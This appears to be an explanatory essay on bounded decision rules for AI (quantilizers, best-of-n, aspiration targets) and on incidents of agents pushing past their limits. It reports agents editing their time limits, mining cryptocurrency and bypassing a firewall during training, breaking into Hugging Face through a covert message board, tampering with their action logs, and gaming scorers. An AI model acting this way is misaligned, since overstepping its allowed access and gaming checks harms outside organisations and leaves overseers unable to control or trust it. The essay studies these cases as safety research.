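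Researchers also disagree about whether mild rules remove the incentive to gain power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers among the decision rules it analyses for a tendency to seek power. Thorstad's objection to counting possible goals applies here too. If power-seeking plans are rare in the distribution a quantilizer draws from, that still limits how often it can choose them. In practice, nobody has a standard way to build a quantilizer, and LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the approach more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

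### The best of n samples

Developers already use something close to a quantilizer. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes n answers to the same question, a scoring program called a reward model rates them, and the user receives the one with the highest rating. Suppose a single answer has probability p of being disastrous. A disastrous answer can win only if the model writes one, so

P(the winner is disastrous) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np

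This holds however bad the reward model is. With p at one in a million and n = 100, the risk is at most one in ten thousand, the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Expected harm is at most n times that of a single answer. A cap on n is therefore a computation limit that directly limits harm, and it doesn't require defining a computer, a helper or an impact.

However, the formula applies only if the model writes each answer independently and the reward model only chooses among them. It no longer applies if the model reads its earlier answers and improves on them. An agent that takes the best of ten options at each of 20 steps can again multiply the probability of a particular sequence by 10²⁰. The formula also assumes a fixed p, which further training can change.

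Sampling more answers brings rapidly diminishing returns. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that if the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the expected quality of the best of n answers is at most √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. The bound on risk, however, grows in proportion to n. Suppose, for example, that one answer in 10,000 gets the reward model's top rating although its true quality is only average.

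| Samples | Quality with a perfect reward model | Chance that a fooling answer wins | Expected quality with the flawed reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.1% | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1% | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 9.5% | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 63% | 1.42 |

With the flawed reward model, quality peaks at around a thousand samples and then falls. This is *over-optimisation*, where raising a flawed score makes the real result worse. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton demonstrated it in 2022 using a separate reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. As they selected harder for the flawed score, the stand-in's rating rose and then fell.

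Sriraman and Block (2026) refine that result in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They respond to Huang and colleagues, who measured success by an answer's average true reward and found that a more complicated method could beat best-of-n. Sriraman and Block instead use the *win rate*, which is how often a judge prefers the chosen answer to an ordinary one. If the reward model agrees with the judge on most pairs of ordinary answers, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method that works from the same samples. A large n still leads to over-optimisation, so they propose a variant that penalises the selection rule for making answers more than M times as likely as the original model would, much like a quantilizer's ceiling of 1/q. They prove that the variant's performance does not decline as n grows.

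How high n can safely go depends on the reward model's worst errors. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), the bound on how far best-of-n falls short of the best policy grows with the reward model's largest error. A low average error therefore gives little assurance if the model badly misjudges a few answers. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) proposes choosing n from data. One of its rules picks the n with the largest improvement that the data support with high confidence, and uses a single sample if they support none. An operator could set a computation limit this way, but it would guard only against failures that appear in the data.

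*Embedded Agency* distinguishes several ways that selecting for a proxy can go wrong and argues that they tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation, so tests at low levels may miss some of them. Deliberate manipulation is the hardest to observe in advance, because an adversary has a reason to wait until testing is over. Good results with 100 samples are therefore weak evidence about results with 100,000.

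### Aiming for a range

Quantilizers and best-of-n still treat a higher score as better. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* argues that safety researchers shouldn't assume there is an objective function that can make a powerful AI behave morally, and explores designs with no utility function. Jobst Heitzig and colleagues develop the idea in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024). The user specifies target ranges for one or more quantities, and the agent looks for a policy whose expected results fall within those ranges.

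Suppose the target for the cauldron is a success probability between 0.955 and 0.965. The robot can reach 0.96 by tossing a coin to decide whether to pour and look or to analyse footage. An extra check that raised the probability to 0.98 would miss the target, so the robot no longer has a reason to keep checking endlessly. But it could also reach 0.96 by taking over the data centre a third of the time and pouring and looking the rest of the time. A second target of at most 20 computer-hours rules out this policy, which would use more than 3,300 hours on average.

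A policy can meet a target on average and still, on rare occasions, take extreme actions. If the robot takes over the data centre once in a thousand times and otherwise tosses its coin, it uses about 15 hours on average and meets both targets. Heitzig's group would use explicit safety criteria to choose among the policies that meet the targets, so whoever writes those criteria must still solve part of the problem.

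The combination of a floor and a ceiling also appears in economics. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) defines satisficing as meeting several thresholds at once, where exceeding one doesn't make up for missing another. O'Neill and colleagues would combine satisficing with computing budgets and caps on data centres' energy use. But their argument is about the economy in which companies develop AI, and they don't offer a decision rule for a machine.

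### Preferences that are cheap to satisfy

Another approach keeps the AI a maximiser but gives it preferences that a modest amount of resources nearly satisfies. Suppose an AI values x units of resources at 1 − 2⁻ˣ. Five units give it a value of about 0.97, and the whole world could add only another 0.03. If its operators promise it five units, and an attempted takeover would succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise leave it with nothing, it does better to accept the offer, because the attempt has an expected value below 0.9. An AI that valued every unit equally would attempt the takeover if success would bring it a million units, because a 90% chance of a million is worth far more to it than five.

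Economists call this pattern diminishing marginal utility, and it makes an agent averse to risk. Forethought, a research organisation, says in a newsletter discussion that this kind of risk aversion is compatible with expected utility maximisation, unlike quantilization, and that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. It also mentions the objection that AIs might reason their way out of risk aversion.

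The arrangement depends on the AI's trust in its operators. If it assigns a 10% chance to their breaking the promise, the offer is worth only 0.87 and the takeover becomes the better option. The approach also helps least with the cauldron robot, the case that started the argument, which is already easy to satisfy and will still take any resources it can get safely.

### The price in performance

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects satisficers and quantilizers as practical safeguards. It argues that these rules would probably reduce performance significantly, because they restrict an agent's planning and execution uniformly, and that they are unlikely to be worth this loss.

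That judgement holds for difficult problems with reliable tests. Brown and colleagues found that a model fixed far more software bugs with 250 attempts than with one. Automatic tests could identify the correct fixes, so a low cap on attempts would have prevented some of them. A company that accepted such a cap would also be competing with companies that didn't.

It is much less convincing for easy tasks and for tasks with a flawed score. The cauldron robot loses only 0.01 by quantilizing at q = 0.1 instead of maximising. In the example of answers that fool the reward model, cutting the number of samples from 10,000 to 1,000 doubles the expected quality and uses a tenth of the computation. An operator could also vary the restriction by decision, letting an agent search freely for a software fix that tests can check but limiting its search when it decides which machines to use.

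In its document, DeepMind also identifies the intuition behind these rules, which is that a system needs more optimisation to find a way of cheating than to find the behaviour its designers want. This is sometimes false. Suppose a programming model solves a problem honestly in 1% of its attempts and tricks the tests in 5%. With 100 attempts, it almost always finds something that passes, and the selected solution is a cheat about 83% of the time and honest about 17% of the time. A cap of ten attempts lowers these rates to about 38% and 8%. Cheating is five times as common as honest solutions under any cap, so the developer has to improve the tests or the model.

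The document is more favourable to limiting how far ahead an agent plans. It cites Farquhar and colleagues (2025), who trained language-model agents without any updates based on outcomes beyond a short horizon, and used an overseer's approval to judge each step. In a software-development task, this avoided cheating that took several steps to set up. Such an agent has little reason to acquire computers that would increase its reward only after the horizon, unless the overseer approves of acquiring them. Like BoMAI, it could still exploit a flaw that increases its reward within the horizon.

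## What AI agents have done when short of time, computation or money

An agent that reaches a limit before finishing its task can work within the limit, give up, or try to get round it. *The AI Scientist* (2024), one of the earlier reports of a language-model agent trying to get round a limit, describes a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that ran machine-learning experiments and wrote them up as papers. Its developers put time limits on the experiments. When an experiment ran over, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

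The system's job was to edit code, and the limit was in code that it could edit. The developors had also done little to isolate its programs from the rest of the machine. The paper doesn't report how often this behaviour occurred. The experiments were unfinished, so more time would have helped the system complete a task rather than become more certain that it had completed one.

Two other episodes from the same project look more like runaway resource use. In one run, the system wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of running processes grew until a person stepped in. In another, it saved a copy of its work at every training step and used nearly a terabyte of storage. *The AI Scientist* doesn't suggest that the system had any use for the extra processes or copies, and both episodes look like programming errors. Caps on processes and storage help against such errors even if an agent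 has no reason to acquire anything.

### Cryptocurrency mining on training computers

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper by a team affiliated with Alibaba, reported a stranger case involving a programming agent called ROME. ROME is small by current standards. It has 30 billion parameters, with about 3 billion active at a time, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*.

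During training, an AI agent used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. It also connected to an outside computer in a way that could bypass the firewall. The team training the agent says that no prompt asked for either action and that the tasks didn't require them. The team began investigating when Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from its training servers. It first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs, and their times matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

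It is unclear whether ROME itself did the mining. The paper attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, but describes it in a section on preparing training data, some of which larger models produced. The paper also calls the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect without saying what it was instrumental to, and does not report how often it occurred.

According to a later social media statement attributed to Alibaba, a model was investigating unusually high processor use on a server and simulated a cryptocurrency miner so that it would have a suspicious process to study. The statement said this all happened in an isolated environment, which conflicts with the paper's account that the behaviour went beyond the intended sandbox. If the statement describes the same episode, the agent wasn't trying to earn money.

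Even if the paper's account is accurate, the incident is weak evidence that an agent gathered resources for its task. Mining turns computing power into money, which is useful for many goals, but nothing in the paper suggests that the agent tried to spend any. The agent also took computers away from their intended work, whereas the Riemann machine takes over other people's computers to work on its problem.

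### Obtaining computers on request, and stopping at a target

*RepliBench* (2025), by Sid Black and colleagues at AISI, tested how well agents can gather resources when they try, which incidents like these don't show. Its 20 families of tasks cover what a model would need to copy itself and keep running, including obtaining money and computers. The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families. With the hardest version of each task, this fell to 9. The models could set up servers with cloud companies but struggled to pass identity checks.

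These tests measured ability rather than inclination, because the researchers told the models what to obtain. The results are also out of date, because the models were from early 2025. In the 2026 intrusion described below, agents obtained working passwords and the use of an outside machine, although no one had told them to look for either.

In *BioBlue* (2025), Roland Pihlakas and colleagues tested what language models are inclined to do in simple text simulations where more is not always better. In some of the simulations, a model has to keep one or more quantities near a target, much as a body regulates its temperature. The models often did well at first, and in some runs they continued to do so until the end. In some longer runs, however, they began to increase one quantity without limit, neglected the target and their other goals, and usually didn't recover.

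BioBlue comes closer than the incidents to testing whether a system stops when it has enough. But it counted overshooting the target as a failure, so a system maximising its score would have stopped at the target. The models continued even though this lowered their scores, unlike the cauldron robot, which continues because doing so raises its expected score. The models' behaviour could come from a tendency to repeat their own recent actions. The results therefore cast doubt on how reliably language models follow a bounded goal, which is a different problem from the one in the cauldron argument.

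### The Hugging Face intrusion

The largest and best-documented case took place in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

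OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, each with its own budget and supposedly cut off from the others. About 95% of those involved in the attack ran on an internal research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its usual filters against hacking switched off for the test.

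ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the specified weakness, which means many agents were unintentionally given an impossible task. Some of these agents looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. OpenAI had replaced the store on 6 July, after heavy traffic from agents caused an outage. The replacement erased an earlier set of messages, but by 8 July agents were communicating through the store again.

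Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day agents used weaknesses in the company's systems to gain further access. Roughly 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours.

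Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that called the attack malicious. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

The figures make these findings look more certain than they are. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. The model made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying.

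### Information about the scorer

To find out why agents joined the attack, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
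| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents acted mainly to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% mainly to find solutions or records. The investigators didn't check these labels in detail and say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report relaying NBC News, Hugging Face described the intrusion as an attempt to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR's investigators give more weight to the scorer as a motive because many agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution.

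The agents also had little need for answers, because in less than four hours they had found a way to work out the correct flag for any task (Greenblatt, 2026). But after reading the ExploitGym paper, they believed that the scorer would examine the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Agents spent days trying to get past this check, but OpenAI hadn't included it, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag.

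The same belief led the agents to tamper with their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contain small tests in which an agent made the record show something other than the command it had run. The investigators found no agent that managed to erase an earlier entry. Safeguards that rely on logs of an agent's computation therefore need to protect those logs against false entries as well as deletion. The agents' reasoning about tampering was about the automated scorer, not human supervisors.

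The agents mostly sought information that they hoped would improve their score, and they acquired resources to help them find it. They took control of a machine that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal. They valued it mainly for its easier access to the internet, and later used it as a base for the attack. By 13 July they also had administrator access to OpenAI's software store. None of the categories in the table is a need for more processing power.

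### Budgets that agents pooled

OpenAI gave each agent a separate budget, but the message board let them combine their efforts. When a new agent arrived with a much larger budget and the same task as the board's founder, the founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its research. The new agent later coordinated hundreds of others.

Some agents with little budget left volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would help the others learn about the scorer. Recruiters looked for low-budget agents and sometimes pressured them. One agent that still had a very large budget agreed to end its run early, reasoning that its chances might already be close to zero.

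The budgets therefore limited how long each agent could run, but not how much work went into a shared project. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. OpenAI had already launched thousands of agents, so they only had to find one another and did not need to create helpers with fresh budgets.

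Early on 12 July, a large share of the attacking agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators suspect that an external process ended those runs, because the agents had not expected their budgets to run out together. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day, which ended the attack.

### Doubt about an answer already in hand

The Hugging Face intrusion is the closest of these cases to the cauldron argument. The agents had an answer, doubted that it would count, and used other people's computers to try to remove the doubt.

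But their doubt was large. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned" and expected the scorer to disqualify them. They were trying to turn a probable failure into a success, whereas the cauldron robot is trying to raise a probability of 0.999 to 0.9999. Their task was also unfinished, because they had seen the flag without breaking into the target as instructed. An agent could behave this way just by continuing to look for a way to pass, even if it didn't care about tiny differences in probability.

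One agent faced a choice more like the cauldron robot's. It had written code to interfere with the scoring process when it submitted its answer, which might have let it succeed without the flag. As its deadline approached, it decided that the evidence for its existing answer was strong enough, with an over 90% chance of being right. It estimated that interfering would help in less than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20% of ruining the task. With that risk, its chance of success would have been at most 80% even if interfering removed every other doubt, compared with over 90% if it did nothing. It deleted the code minutes before submitting.

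This is the same calculation that makes the cauldron robot wary of owners who might empty the cauldron. The agent's reasoning does not show what it would have done if interfering had carried no risk, and it was only one of more than a thousand agents.

None of the incidents or tests described here shows a system gathering resources to reduce a small remaining doubt about a finished task. This is only weak evidence that agents wouldn't do it. An ExploitGym agent, for instance, shuts down when it submits its answer, so it can't keep checking afterwards. However, the models in AISI's token-budget experiments often stopped long before using up the computation they already had.

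### Training that rewards a pass

A simpler explanation is that developers train models to pass tests, and models learn to do whatever gets them a pass. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning from more than 100 researchers. They argue that training on rewards encourages a system to find any strategy that scores well, including ones that exploit a badly specified reward or break an unstated constraint. On this view, a time limit or an isolated environment is one more obstacle to the system's reward. They chose the cases for being surprising, so the collection can't show how common such behaviour is.

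OpenAI's account of the intrusion is similar. Its technical report describes the models' actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the evaluations, and says that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) includes the heading "Difficult tasks without a safe exit" in its discussion of the causes.

The test's grading may have made this worse. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian article relaying reporting by Fortune and The New York Times, describes an analysis by computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors. They found that an agent that couldn't solve its task got the same failing grade whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. Knox thinks this grading was probably one reason for what the agents did.

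A small calculation shows why the grading matters. Suppose a pass scores 1, admitting failure scores 0, and getting caught cheating scores −c. If an agent cannot solve the task honestly and its cheating succeeds with probability p, cheating has a higher expected score than admitting failure when

p > c/(1 + c)

With no extra penalty, c is 0, and cheating is worthwhile at any chance of success. If c is 1, the chance must be above 50%, and if c is 9, above 90%. An agent facing an impossible task under OpenAI's grading therefore risked nothing by cheating, even if it had no interest in resources.

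Financiarul also describes an Anthropic experiment that tests the role of training more directly. Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for using known loopholes in its tasks. The model then became more willing to break rules in new simulations, and in a cybersecurity exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the correct answers. This supports the idea that rewarded shortcuts can become a broader habit, but it doesn't establish that the same thing happened to OpenAI's agents. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how those agents' behaviour arose in training.

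Many agents helped others even though this set back their own task, which rewards for passing tests don't explain. Training may account for that too. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain situations, so they may have treated requests on the message board as instructions.

The intrusion was one of many reported incidents, although the available counts provide little information about motives. Financiarul, citing Fortune, reports more than 100 incidents in which agents from major laboratories left their test environments and attacked outside organisations, including US government websites. SGGP reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but made only 27 of those cases public. Neither figure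 can be converted to a rate without the number of test runs.

If a task can be completed honestly, an agent that has learned in training to get past obstacles should stop once it expects to pass, while a maximiser should continue for as long as it can safely reduce its doubt about passing. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could give an agent such a task, let it keep running after the work is done, and leave unused computers within easy reach.
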